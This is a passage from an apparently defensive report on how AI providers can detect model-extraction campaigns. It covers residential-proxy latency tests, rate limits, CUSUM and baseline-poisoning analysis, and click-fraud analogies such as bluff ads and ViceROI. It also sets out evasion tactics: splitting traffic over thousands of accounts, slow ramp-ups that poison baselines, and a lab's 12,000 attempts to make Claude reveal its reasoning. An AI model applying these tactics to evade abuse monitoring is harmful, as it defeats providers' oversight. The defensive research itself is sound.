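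Bitsight had been paying for access to IPIDEA's brands in order to count their addresses. From 1 February it could not count them for 24 days, because its accounts had run out of data and customers could no longer log in to buy more, so the gap overstates the damage to IPIDEA. On 15 February, during the gap, Santos counted over 5.2 million addresses on other proxy services. Nearly 430,000 of them belonged to devices infected with Vo1d, malware that had supplied IPIDEA. When Bitsight regained access around 25 February, it found 2.24 million IPIDEA addresses on the first day, about as many as before. Santos concludes that Google had disabled IPIDEA's sales operation but left the operators in control of the devices.

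Proxyway's *We Tested Smartproxy.org's IP Pool* supports this. Proxyway, a review site that earns affiliate fees, bought a week's access from another seller a few weeks after Google's action and collected 2.02 million addresses, 38.21 per cent of which were in a database of addresses that IPIDEA had used in January. The overlap does not prove that IPIDEA was the supplier, because one device can run several companies' proxy code, and IPinfo found 46 per cent of residential proxy addresses in more than one provider's pool.

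In July, the FBI, Google and other companies took similar action against NetNut, a network of at least two million devices owned by the Nasdaq-listed company Alarum Technologies. The FBI seized hundreds of domains (Krebs, 2026, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*). By then Google had learned from the IPIDEA case that operators who lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it. Google now says that lasting disruption requires action against several connected networks. A provider facing extraction can therefore expect such operations to interrupt a campaign's supply of addresses, but probably only for weeks.

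### Detecting a proxy by its delay

Because home IP addresses change often, Chiapponi and colleagues looked for a sign of the proxy in the connection itself. Their test uses TCP, which carries data reliably between two machines, and TLS, which encrypts it. Nearly every secure website relies on both. A residential proxy splits the TCP connection in two, one part from the scraper to the proxy and the other from the home device to the website. The proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so the TLS session still runs all the way from the scraper to the website.

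The website's server can detect a proxy by comparing two response times. It first sends a TCP message and measures how long the acknowledgement takes to arrive, which gives the round-trip time to the machine at the other end of the TCP connection. Shortly afterwards it sends a TLS message that only the true client can answer, and times that reply. On a direct connection, the same machine answers both messages, so the two times are close. If the scraper instead connects through a home device that is 20 milliseconds away from the server, and the scraper's computer is another 180 milliseconds beyond it, the TCP reply takes 20 milliseconds and the TLS reply takes 200. The 180-millisecond gap reveals the proxy. The server can make this comparison before it delivers any content, without running a script on the client.

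In *BADPASS*, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues tested this with 22 rented machines in 11 locations, from Brazil to Japan. Each machine acted as both client and server. It repeatedly contacted the others, each time once directly and once through each of four commercial proxy providers. One provider cancelled the researchers' subscription early on. The experiment ran for 110 days in 2022 and produced 92.7 million usable connections.

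The gap was 20 milliseconds or less on 97 per cent of direct connections, but on less than 1 per cent of connections through any of the four proxy providers. With a threshold of 50 milliseconds, the test wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of direct connections and missed 1.93 per cent of proxied ones. Delays in the first TCP exchange can hide a proxy by making the gap look smaller. When the researchers replaced the measurement from that exchange with the slowest one from each connection, the test missed 9.68 per cent of proxied connections. The test was no less reliable when client and server were both in a region where the proxy provider had many devices.

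These error rates are far better than those of the fingerprint rules in the previous section. If one connection in a thousand came through a residential proxy, about 71 per cent of flagged connections would be proxied. But the direct connections in the experiment ran between well-connected data centres, while a real customer might have a weak mobile signal. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same data they used to report the error rates. Chiapponi (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating the New Generation of Scraping Bots*, later studied how the client's environment affects false positives and applied the test to real scraping traffic at Amadeus.

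Ramesh, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *CalcuLatency*, developed a related test that they recommend as a lightweight first step for labelling proxies. It compares the latency of a network-level probe, which stops at the proxy, with that of an exchange that has to reach the client. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) notes that the test can't detect a proxy running on the client's own computer, because both measurements end in the same place.

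The TCP and TLS test does not detect most virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's address but leave the TCP connection intact. It does flag SSH forwarding, which engineers use for ordinary remote work. It also fails when an intermediary decrypts the traffic and opens a new TLS session to the server, as some corporate security products do, because the intermediary then answers both messages itself.

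Residential proxy companies could do the same, but Chiapponi and colleagues think this is unlikely. Scrapers would have to let the proxy company read and possibly alter their data, and the extra work might lead the owners of the home devices to notice the software. They also argue that proxy companies do not control the devices' operating systems, so they cannot easily delay the TCP reply. This may be too confident, because other researchers have since reported fundamental flaws in tests based on such delays.

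Chiapponi and colleagues also found a way to recognise particular proxy companies. When a server ignored the first message of a connection, an ordinary client retried from the same address, whereas the residential proxies retried from other homes, using three or four addresses per request on average, usually in different countries. Two of the companies retried in a distinctive pattern, which could help a defender connect a campaign to its proxy supplier. However, a server has to ignore a connection attempt to see the pattern, which would delay honest customers too.

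### What an address reveals at a model API

A data-centre address is a warning sign on a shopping site but expected on an API, because honest customers run their software on rented servers. Blocking flagged networks could have stopped more than four fifths of the bots that Venugopalan and colleagues bought, but on an API it would cut off much of the provider's legitimate business. Lists of individual addresses have a similar problem, since cloud companies reassign addresses between customers.

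A residential address can be more unusual than a server's. Many developers work from home, so a single home address is weak evidence. But a key that sends requests from hundreds of households in a dozen countries on the same day doesn't look like a developer at home or a company's server. The round-trip test could confirm that the requests came through a proxy. If the provider puts a content delivery network in front of its API, that network has to take the measurements, because the customer's connection ends there. The provider would also need to measure its own false positive rate, since some companies send all their traffic through a gateway on another continent.

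An extraction campaign has little reason to use residential proxies for its API requests, though. It can send those requests directly from the same cloud companies that honest customers use, which leaves no gap for the delay test to measure. Household addresses are more useful at sign-up and in chat subscriptions, where providers expect people to connect from home, so address checks and the delay test probably belong there.

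Country checks are similarly limited. An IP address shows the provider only where a connection appears to start, and a customer in China can rent one in a permitted country. The United States had 14 per cent of the residential proxy addresses that IPinfo saw in one 30-day period. Anthropic also refuses to sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but a subsidiary in Singapore has a genuine Singaporean address, so the provider needs company records to find out who owns the subsidiary.

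Anthropic nevertheless used addresses in its February investigation, to work out who was behind accounts rather than to judge single requests. It also used request metadata, which led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it combined metadata and infrastructure indicators with the timing of the company's published product plans. Anthropic has not explained how much the addresses contributed, so their value can't be separated from that of the metadata. An address that many accounts share may still help link them, even if it has a clean reputation.

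Intermediaries also weaken this use. When a customer reaches a model through a cloud platform or an aggregator, the model's developer may see only that company's address, which is legitimate and carries many other customers' requests. Blocking the address would harm all of those customers. The delay test cannot measure anything beyond the intermediary either, because the customer's TLS session ends there and the intermediary opens a new one. Chiapponi and colleagues described the same limitation for corporate security products, but at a model API it affects some of the main routes that campaigns use.

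The intermediary's own logs still contain the missing information. A cloud platform knows which customer sent a request and from where, and it could run the address and delay checks itself. An aggregator could attach a stable code to each customer's requests, so that the AI provider could tell customers apart without learning their names. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI companies. The operator of a relay that exists to get around the provider's restrictions has no reason to cooperate, and the provider can trace the relay's traffic only as far as its servers.

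## Detecting abnormal rates and volumes

Even when a relay or cloud platform hides who sent a request, the AI provider knows which account to charge for it. The provider can therefore count each account's requests and look for unusual volumes, as banks and phone companies do.

### Fixed limits

The simplest check is a fixed limit on requests per minute. Many services enforce one with a token bucket, which allows short bursts but controls the long-run rate. Suppose a customer's bucket holds up to 60 tokens and gains one per second until it is full. (These tokens are permits, not the units of text that a model processes.) Each request uses one token, and the server refuses requests while the bucket is empty. A customer who sends 100 requests at once when the bucket is full gets 60 answers and 40 errors. In any hour, the customer can make at most 3,660 successful requests, using 60 saved tokens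 and 3,600 new ones.

The Claude API limits request rates with token buckets, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. A limit of 60 requests per minute may be enforced as one per second, which leaves little room for bursts. Each limit covers a customer's whole organisation. For the Claude Opus 4 models, the standard limits range from 1,000 requests per minute in the lowest tier to 10,000 in the highest. Monthly spending caps range from $500 to $200,000, and new customers may start with lower limits until they have a history.

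These limits stop one customer from taking too much capacity, but they are too high to reveal most extraction. An account limited to 1,000 requests per minute could send 1.44 million a day. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 a day at the campaign's peak, which is less than one per minute.

Card issuers and online merchants use velocity rules, which limit how many events one card, account, device or address may produce in a given time. They use these rules against card testing, in which criminals make rapid small payments with stolen card numbers to learn which ones still work. A limit on payments per card can miss this, because the criminal may try each number only once. A limit on cards per device works better, since few honest shoppers pay with more than five cards in an hour. If the criminal also changes devices, the issuer may still notice dozens of its cards being used for tiny payments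 at the same shop.

Card testing also causes many declined payments, because some of the stolen numbers no longer work. Most extraction requests succeed, but operators who are still looking for a method may produce a similar run of failures. Anthropic describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A velocity rule that counted failed attempts might have detected these attempts before the campaign started, unless the lab had spread them over many accounts.

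### Comparing customers with their own past

Customers differ so much that one limit rarely suits them all. In the 1990s, phone companies began to compare each customer's behaviour with that customer's past behaviour to detect cloning. Mobile phones at the time broadcast their identification numbers without encryption, and criminals programmed captured numbers into other phones so that the network charged the real customers for the criminals' calls.

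Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, studied four months of calls from the New York area, labeled with the help of customers who disputed their bills. They could not reliably classify single calls, because a call from Brooklyn is normal for someone who lives there but unusual for a customer from Boston, and honest customers sometimes make unusual calls too. They therefore compared each day of an account's calls with that account's first 30 days, after checking that those days were free of fraud.

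For each kind of call it monitored, one phone-fraud detector recorded the mean of the account's daily usage and its standard deviation, which measures how much usage varied from day to day. If a customer averaged five minutes a day of night-time calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two, a day with 15 minutes scored (15 − 5) / 2 = 5. A day with three minutes scored zero, because only increases counted. The same increase would score lower for a customer whose usage varied more.

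Their full system, DC-1, learned from past fraud which kinds of call to monitor, and it combined 11 monitors. They tested it on 5,000 days of account activity, a fifth of them fraudulent. They assumed that a false alarm cost $5 of an analyst's time and that each undetected minute of fraudulent calls cost 40 cents.

| Detector | Accuracy | Cost on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 80% | $18,111 |
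| Overlapping calls and impossible travel | 82% | $17,578 |
| High total usage | 88% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-made detectors combined | 90% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 92% | $5,403 |

A detector that used only total usage avoided 62 per cent of the cost of doing nothing, compared with 70 per cent for DC-1. Fawcett and Provost warn that this figure may overstate its value, because its false alarms annoy the best customers and could cost far more than $5 each. The second detector in the table looked for simultaneous calls, or calls from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in time. Its alarms were usually right, but most fraudulent days contained neither sign. Neither sign would be much use on an API, where honest customers often send simultaneous requests from servers in several places.

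A stolen API key, like a cloned phone, gives access to the account of an honest customer with established habits. In one hacking case, Anthropic found that an attacker had used a stolen key for about three weeks, and comparing this activity with the owner's normal usage might have revealed it sooner. But if an operator opens an account for extraction, there is no legitimate usage to compare against, and a profile built from the account's first month would treat extraction as normal.

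### Comparing customers with each other

A provider can compare a new account with others of the same age on the same plan. If 99 per cent of week-old accounts send fewer than 600 requests a day, an account that sends 5,000 stands out. But one account in a hundred will always be above the 99th percentile, whether or not any are abusive, and many of these will be the provider's most valuable new customers. The choice of group also matters, because a company that sorts insurance claims may look extreme among businesses that run small chatbots but ordinary among other claims processors.

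Comparisons across customers can be unstable as well. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested several such comparisons on a public log of about a million chat messages. One raised an alarm when the busiest accounts had an unusually large share of the week's traffic. Khilar set the threshold so that about 1 per cent of periods without an extraction campaign should trigger it, but 14.2 per cent did. An API's traffic may be steadier than this log's, or less steady if a few large customers dominate it.

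### Detecting a small, sustained rise

A limit on single days misses a change that is small but lasts. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method from factory quality control that adds up small deviations until they become convincing. Each day it updates a total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the day's number of requests, μ is the customer's usual daily mean, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total S never falls below zero, so a quiet month does not offset a later surge. The provider raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

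For example, a customer might average 100 requests a day with a standard deviation of 10. Typical choices are k = 5 (half a standard deviation) and h = 40 (four standard deviations). For comparison, a fixed limit of 130 requests a day is three standard deviations above the mean. In this example, the customer's usage rises by about 12 per cent from day 4.

| Day | Requests | Requests minus 105 | S |
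|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | 104 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 101 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 108 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 115 | 10 | 13 |
| 6 | 111 | 6 | 19 |
| 7 | 117 | 12 | 31 |
| 8 | 109 | 4 | 35 |
| 9 | 114 | 9 | 44 |

CUSUM raises an alarm on day 9, the sixth day of the rise, although no day came close to 130.

This sensitivity causes many false alarms at scale. If a customer's daily counts vary independently and follow a normal distribution, these settings produce a false alarm about once every 340 days, so a provider with 100,000 such customers would get about 300 a day. Real customers would cause more, because many are quieter at weekends and successful ones keep growing, and CUSUM detects these changes in usage too.

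The more a campaign resembles normal traffic, the longer it takes to detect. Khilar gives a standard result that the best possible test accumulating evidence week by week needs about ln(1/α) / D weeks on average, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm and D measures how much a campaign changes the weekly scores. With α at 1 per cent, a campaign with D = 1 takes about five weeks to detect. If its operator makes it blend in better and D falls to 0.25, detection takes about 18 weeks, by which time the operator may have enough answers.

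### Splitting a campaign across accounts

All these methods are weaker when an operator spreads requests over many accounts. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba show over 151 million exchanges in the 92 days from May to July, or about 1.64 million a day. The average across the 3,500 accounts active at the peak would be roughly 470 per account per day, or one every three minutes. The true average may have been lower, since the first pool alone held nearly 5,000 accounts. The accounts in Moonshot's relay averaged only about 6 exchanges a day each.

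A per-account limit could detect the average Alibaba account but not the average relay account, which made only six requests a day. A limit of 200 requests a day, for example, would catch the average Alibaba account, but also many honest businesses. Alibaba could have stayed within that limit at the same total volume by using about 8,200 accounts. Matching the relay's average would have taken more than 270,000. A limit therefore makes a campaign harder to run even if it never identifies an abuser, because the operator has to open more accounts and pass more sign-up checks.

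Spending caps may restrict such accounts more than request limits do. An account that sends 470 requests a day sends about 14,100 a month, so it stays below a $500 cap only if the average request costs less than 3.5 cents. Requests for long coding tasks can easily cost more. Someone using a stolen key is less restricted if the key's legitimate owner has a higher cap.

*Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that extraction operators spread requests over pools of premium accounts to avoid usage limits, and that central systems route requests according to availability and remaining quotas. This may create a detectable pattern, because honest customers' volumes vary widely. A provider could investigate if hundreds of accounts sent nearly the same volume each day, just below a limit.

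The provider can also count queries by topic instead of by account, much as a card issuer can count small payments at one shop instead of payments per card. The count for a topic stays the same however many accounts share the work. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the volumes in the agencies' September advisory range from thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

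Khilar tested this idea with simulated campaigns, each using 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 maths questions a week, or roughly five per account per day. On 17 weeks of data not used in the design, a scan for unusually busy topics caught 61 per cent of the campaigns, with a false alarm rate of 1.5 per cent. Running the scan on every account that had sent at least five messages in the week raised the detection rate to 84 per cent, but also raised the false alarm rate to 11.3 per cent.

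These results probably overstate what a provider could achieve, because the 50 accounts made up a large share of the small test populations. At a real provider, they might be one account in two thousand. Counting by topic also flagged legitimate use. When ten simulated customer accounts tested the model on a standard set of maths problems, the scan raised an alarm 46 per cent of the time.

### How a slow increase changes the baseline

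Customers' habits change, so a provider has to update its baselines. In Khilar's data, thresholds based only on early weeks gave false alarms in 12 per cent of later weeks instead of the intended 1 per cent. The usual solution is a rolling baseline, which covers the most recent weeks. But any abuse that goes undetected in those weeks becomes part of the baseline, a problem called baseline poisoning.

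Suppose an alarm goes off when an account's weekly volume is more than 30 per cent above its average for the previous four weeks. An account that has been sending 100 requests a week starts to grow by 10 per cent each week. The average rises too, so the account is never more than about 26 per cent above it. After half a year the account sends nearly 1,200 requests a week and has not set off the alarm. If the provider also compares each week's volume with a frozen reference, the average for the original four weeks, the account crosses the 30 per cent threshold in the third week of growth.

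Khilar measured this effect on a detector that looks for groups of accounts asking about unusual topics. The detector caught 95 per cent of campaigns that started suddenly, but only 12 per cent of those that had grown steadily through the eight weeks used for calibration. A frozen reference raised the second figure to 44 per cent, with a false alarm rate of 5.2 per cent. Khilar also tested for a growing gap between the frozen and rolling references, but this caught only 3 per cent of the slow campaigns.

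A frozen reference is therefore only a partial remedy, and it becomes less accurate as honest customers change their behavior. Khilar still advises providers to keep frozen copies of their baselines alongside the rolling ones and to check whether their thresholds are drifting. Poisoning a baseline that covers all customers should be harder at a real provider than in the experiment, because one campaign contributes a much smaller share of the traffic. An account's own baseline lacks this protection because the operator produces all of the account's history.

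Gradual growth isn't suspicious in itself either. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page has advised customers to increase their traffic gradually, because a sharp rise can trigger a separate "acceleration limit".

### The advisory's volume signals

The table compares how three kinds of honest customer and the two campaigns would probably appear on the three volume signals that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. Its entries are inferred from how such customers normally buy and use access, not measured.

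| | High usage for a flat price | Maximum use from the first day | Enterprise-scale throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company launching a product | No, if it pays per use | Rarely, because it tests the product first | Yes, if the product succeeds |
| Team evaluating a model | Only if it uses a subscription | Often | Briefly |
| Company processing a backlog | No, if it pays per use | Often | Yes, until the work is done |
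| Alibaba's accounts, about 470 a day each | Depends on the plan | Unknown | Only when added together |
| Moonshot's relay, about 6 a day each | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only when added together |

Comparing usage with price helps only where the price is flat. If ten developers share a $200 subscription and use as much as would cost $3,000 through the API, the provider can see that the account is unusual. But on the API, and on plans with metered usage such as those described in Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan*, the bill grows with usage, so the comparison is of little help. The three honest customers would probably pay per use, so they would not normally trigger this signal. The false positives would mostly be individual subscribers who run coding agents all day, and a provider may want to limit their usage anyway because it loses money on them.

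Maximum use from the first day is a better fit for accounts opened in bulk and used until the provider bans them. SecureWorld contrasts it with the gradual growth expected of ordinary customers. But a team choosing between models may open an account on Friday and run 50,000 test questions over the weekend. A company with a backlog may also start at its maximum rate, and Anthropic has a service for such work that accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, about seven months of activity for an average Alibaba account. Low starting limits reduce the damage a new account can do, but they also make this signal less informative because more honest newcomers reach their maximum immediately.

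A check for enterprise-scale throughput would flag a successful product launch before it flagged either campaign. Alibaba's 1.64 million exchanges a day were on that scale in total, but the 470 a day per account were not. To see the total, the provider would first have to discover that the accounts belonged together, or find a payment method or relay that they shared, and then add up the traffic.

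Duration could help rule out some false positives. Evaluations and backlogs end, often within days, whereas Alibaba's campaign lasted months. Duration is less useful for a product launch, where the extra traffic is supposed to last. A company planning a launch can ask for a higher limit in advance and explain why it needs one, which gives the provider something to check besides the volume. A front company could make the same request, but it would need a plausible product.

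## Judging traffic by its economic results, as click-fraud filters do

Request counts rarely show what a customer wants the answers for. Advertisers have a similar problem with clicks and deal with it partly by looking at what happens next, such as whether the visitor buys anything. Ad networks can also look at who earns money from the clicks.

### Why one false click can look real

In pay-per-click advertising, publishers (the owners of the websites and apps that show the ads) typically receive about 70 per cent of what advertisers pay for each click. Dishonest publishers, advertisers' competitors and the ad network itself can all gain from false clicks. Dave, Guha and Zhang (2012) point out in *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks* that the network keeps its share of the payment for every false click it fails to catch, although this puts its reputation at risk. Haddadi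 (2010) writes in *Fighting Online Click-Fraud Using Bluff Ads* that advertisers would like to call every click fraudulent and pay for none.

Dave and colleagues use "click-spam" to mean clicks that an advertiser pays for even though the visitor has no interest in the advertiser's site. They avoid the word "fraud" because a motive is hard to prove. The Media Rating Council, the industry's accreditation body, takes the same position in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) and rules only on whether traffic is valid.

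Interest is hard to observe too. Dave and colleagues studied malware called TDL-4, which ran inside the victim's browser. It waited until the victim clicked on a search result, then clicked on one ad in the background and did nothing for the next 24 hours. The ad network received a click from a real browser at a home address, at a natural time. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Empowered Real-Time Bidding for Online Advertisement Auctioning* (2022) also describes clicks by people hired to click on ads as impossible to distinguish from normal ones.

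Even a sale does not always prove that a click was worth paying for. The researchers found that people who mistyped an Indian bank's address as icicbank.com reached an unused domain, where a script automatically clicked on an ad for the real bank. These visitors were real customers and behaved like them, but the bank had paid for people who were already trying to reach its site.

### Filters, reviews and refunds

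A click on an ad goes first to the ad network, which records it and redirects the browser to the advertiser's page. The network then decides whether to charge the advertiser for the click, normally starting by removing duplicates such as double clicks. One network in the 2012 study repeatedly charged for more distinct clicks than the researchers' server received, and the researchers suspected that it wasn't removing duplicates.

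The remaining clicks go through a set of rule-based filters. *ViceROI* (Dave, Guha and Zhang, 2013) summarises a 2006 audit by Tuzhilin, an outside expert, which found that Google used several filters, each designed for a specific kind of attack. The large ad network that Dave, Guha and Zhang worked with had nearly a hundred. When a filter catches a click, the visitor still reaches the advertiser's page, but the network does not charge the advertiser.

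A slower review follows, often after a complaint. For example, an advertiser may report thousands of clicks from one address and no customers, and the network may then write a filter for that address. Such attacks can run for months before anyone notices, and one group took at least $14 million over four years. If the network has already billed the advertiser, it can issue a refund.

Networks also use sales figures to adjust prices. An advertiser can put the network's code on its payment confirmation page, so that the network learns of each "conversion" (a purchase or another result the advertiser wants). If a publisher's visitors rarely convert, the network gives all advertisers a discount on that publisher's clicks. This reduces what a dishonest publisher earns without the network having to decide whether any particular click was fraudulent.

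### Measuring click-spam by adding friction

An advertiser can estimate click-spam without the ad network's help. Dave and colleagues based a 2012 experiment on the idea that people who want to reach a page will put up with more inconvenience than people who don't. They sent some visitors straight to the advertiser's page and others through an extra page that made them wait five seconds, click a link or solve a CAPTCHA.

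They then counted engaged visitors, defined loosely as people who stayed for at least five seconds and, on a computer, moved the mouse at least once. They also ran control ads made of random words, assuming hardly anyone would click them intentionally. Clicks on the control ads showed how many uninterested visitors got past the extra page.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real ad and the control ad each appear equally often:

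| | Straight to the page | Through the extra page |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who arrive from the real ad | 1,000 | 200 |
| Visitors who arrive from the control ad | not needed | 50 |
| Engaged visitors from the real ad | 60 | 20 |

Of the 200 who got past the extra page, about 150 were interested, and 20 of those 150 became engaged. If interested visitors on the direct route become engaged at the same rate, 60 engaged visitors imply 450 interested ones. About 45 per cent of the direct clicks were therefore genuine. The general formula is

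genuine share = g_d × (l − l′ × d/d′) / (n × g_i)

where g_d and g_i are the engaged visitors on the direct and extra-page routes, n is the number of direct arrivals, l and l′ are arrivals through the extra page from the real and control ads, and d and d′ are the numbers of times those two ads appeared. The result is an estimate for the whole ad. It can't identify which clicks were false.

The researchers ran 216 ads on ten networks, mostly in early 2012, and received about 85,000 clicks. For an ad aimed at people searching for a celebrity, 29 per cent of visitors clicked through the extra page, 13 per cent waited five seconds and 4 per cent solved the CAPTCHA. The CAPTCHA was useless for the estimate because it turned away interested and uninterested visitors alike. The estimates stabilised after about 25 engaged visitors, a number that a small advertiser might take a long time to reach.

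For search ads, two of the three estimates roughly matched the share of clicks that Google and Bing charged for. The third matched after the researchers accounted for more than 50 clicks from browser toolbars that hijack searches. These matches support the method only if Google and Bing were filtering clicks on search ads well, as the researchers assumed.

Mobile ads attracted too few engaged visitors for a reliable estimate, but the raw data still showed poor-quality traffic. One network charged for over a third of clicks even though more than 95 per cent of its visitors left within a second. On another, people clicked on the nonsense ad about as often as on the real one.

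### Looking for abnormal revenue

ViceROI works from inside the ad network. Dave and colleagues argue that because click-spammers risk losing their income or being prosecuted, they will only commit fraud if it earns them more than honest publishers make. A network cannot see a publisher's costs, but it can measure revenue per user, which the researchers found to be a close substitute for return on investment (ROI).

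The detector adds up the revenue from each user of a publisher's site and takes the logarithm of each total, since the totals vary enormously. It sorts these values, records 100 evenly spaced points in the distribution, and compares each point with the average for a group of trusted publishers. If a typical user earns the trusted publishers 5 cents and the suspect 50 cents, the suspect's points in the middle of the distribution will be far above the average. The detector flags the publisher when the differences add up to more than a threshold, and the network can then stop charging for clicks from the abnormal part of the distribution. Comparing distributions also helps when a publisher mixes real visitors with bots.

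The researchers tested ViceROI on three weeks of data from January 2013, covering millions of clicks and thousands of publishers. At a false positive rate of about 0.5 per cent, which the network would accept, ViceROI found 23.6 per cent of the click-spam, with a precision of 88.3 per cent. It caught more clicks than 98 per cent of the network's existing filters and had a lower false positive rate than 73 per cent of them. The network adopted several parts of the approach.

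The reported rates imply that about 14 per cent of the test cases were bad. If only one case in a thousand were bad, precision would be about 4.5 per cent.

The labels used to judge the detector in this test were imperfect because they came partly from the network's own filters. But the researchers investigated about a hundred of the flagged websites by hand and found no obvious false positives, although they could not work out how several of the sites operated. The detector caught six kinds of click-spam without a special rule for any of them.

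In simulated attempts at evasion, ViceROI stopped flagging a publisher once honest visitors made up about half of its traffic. A spammer could also escape by using roughly 100 times as many infected computers to earn the same money, so the detector makes fraud less profitable even when it misses it.

Some publishers in the data were faking conversions, which protected them from the network's discounts. To catch more of them, the researchers put a nonsensical form behind a nonsensical ad. The form asked for details such as a "mobile pen number", and 734 visitors submitted it in 26 days. More than half of the submissions came through two publishers that used the same malware, which waited 60 to 160 seconds and then submitted the form blank. The researchers recommend counting only real purchases as conversions, because those cost money to fake.

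### Bluff ads

The nonsense ads in both studies built on Haddadi's idea of a bluff ad, which an interested person should ignore. It may show irrelevant text to the right audience, or sensible text to people outside its intended audience. The ad network mixes a few bluff ads in with real ones, charges nobody for them, and treats users or publishers as suspicious if an unusually high proportion of their clicks are on bluff ads.

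Haddadi's own test was tiny. Haddadi ran ads on Google's search pages for three weeks, targeting British women searching for travel in Asia. A genuine travel ad received two clicks from 264 views, and a bluff ad about internet routing received none from 140. Even if both ads had the same underlying click rate, there was about a one in three chance that nobody would click on the bluff ad. Haddadi also kept the ads off other websites to avoid bots, so the test could not show whether bots would click on bluff ads.

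Dave and colleagues doubt that bluff ads can identify individual offenders. If bluff ads made up 1 per cent of all ads, malware that clicked once a day would take about 100 days to click one, and the ad network would give up about 1 per cent of its revenue. When a publisher tricks real people into clicking, blocking those people punishes the wrong party. The researchers prefer to run a few bluff ads, study the clicks they attract and look for the same patterns elsewhere.

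*Clicktok* (Nagaraja and Shah, 2019) presents a related method in which the network plants a pattern of "bait clicks" on a user's device to expose malware that copies the user's behaviour. The paper reports a detection rate of 95 per cent.

### How well verification works now

Many ads are now sold in automatic auctions while a page loads. Advertisers pay verification companies, such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), to check whether people or bots see the ads. These companies can warn an advertiser before it bids ("pre-bid" filtering), or identify a bot after the ad has appeared and take that view off the bill. General invalid traffic, such as bots that openly identify themselves, should be easy to find with standard lists, but sophisticated invalid traffic requires closer analysis.

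In March 2025, Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* suggested that ad-verification tools were missing even bots that should have been easy to detect. Adalytics, which competes with the verification companies, examined over seven years of web visits that it knew came from harmless bots, such as those that archive pages. In its sample, an IAS tool labelled 17 per cent of visits by self-declared bots as human, and 77 per cent of visits by undeclared ones. Ads from thousands of brands had reached bots, including some ads with code that suggested the advertiser was paying to avoid bots. One expert told the trade publication AdExchanger that the detection technology itself had failed.

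DoubleVerify (2025) replied that advertisers don't pay for these views because it removes them from the bill afterwards. It reviewed 115 examples from the report and found no trace of its own measurement in 62. It says it had correctly detected every view for which it still held full data. Over 90 per cent of the examples involved URLScan, a security tool that does not normally declare itself as a bot. DoubleVerify also says that its pre-bid filter reduces views by self-declared bots from under 1 per cent to under 0.03 per cent of the total. The Media Rating Council's rules require filtering after an ad appears but not before, which partly supports DoubleVerify's position.

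Neither side has established how often advertisers pay for bots. DoubleVerify checked its work against its own records, and its reply does not explain the results for IAS. Adalytics says that some clients' invoices suggested they had paid for bots, but it based its published results only on public data. It makes no claim about the scale of the problem or who was at fault.

On 27 April 2026, a federal judge allowed DoubleVerify's false advertising claim and most of its other claims against Adalytics to proceed. The judge found some of the allegations sufficient but not "overly compelling" (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*). The court had to assume at this stage that DoubleVerify's factual allegations were true (MediaPost, *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*), so the ruling is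 not evidence that DoubleVerify's filters work. PPC Land reports that DoubleVerify is accused in a separate lawsuit of overbilling customers for ads shown to declared bots.

In September 2026 the ad exchange BidSwitch began offering its suppliers free Adalytics audits as a second check on top of its existing filters (Rijo, *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*, 2026). Verification still has commercial value despite the dispute. The audience-measurement company Nielsen agreed to buy DoubleVerify in a deal worth $2.15 billion (AdNews, *Nielsen to acquire DoubleVerify in $US2.15 billion deal*, 2026) and completed the purchase by early December. The bot traffic that Venugopalan and colleagues bought is still better evidence of error rates than Adalytics' or DoubleVerify's account, because the researchers knew the source of every request and had no product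 to sell.

### What economic evidence an AI provider has

These researchers studied advertising, so applying their methods to a model API is an inference. Dave and colleagues describe the ad network's view of users as broad but shallow, and the advertiser's as narrow but deep. An AI provider resembles the ad network because it can compare requests from all of its customers but can't see what they do with the answers. The same paragraph of text could help a shopper choose a tent or become a training example, and the provider has no confirmation page to distinguish the two uses. Asking customers would help only a little, since the dishonest ones would lie.

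The friction experiment probably would not work on an API. It relies on click-spammers having no interest in the advertiser's page, whereas an extraction operator badly wants the model's answers. If a provider made sign-up more tedious, a merely curious developer might give up before the operator did.

Bluff ads have no close equivalent in model APIs either, because a person can ignore a bluff ad and lose nothing, while an honest customer who was given a decoy answer would be getting a faulty product.

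ViceROI's reasoning is more useful, although a provider can apply only half of it. An ad network can measure a click-spammer's income because the money passes through the network. The gain from extraction is a better or cheaper model at another company, so it doesn't appear in the provider's accounts. But the provider knows what each customer pays and what the same usage would cost at full price, so it can look for customers who pay an unusually small share of the full price. The American security agencies suggest a simple version of this, comparing usage with subscription price.

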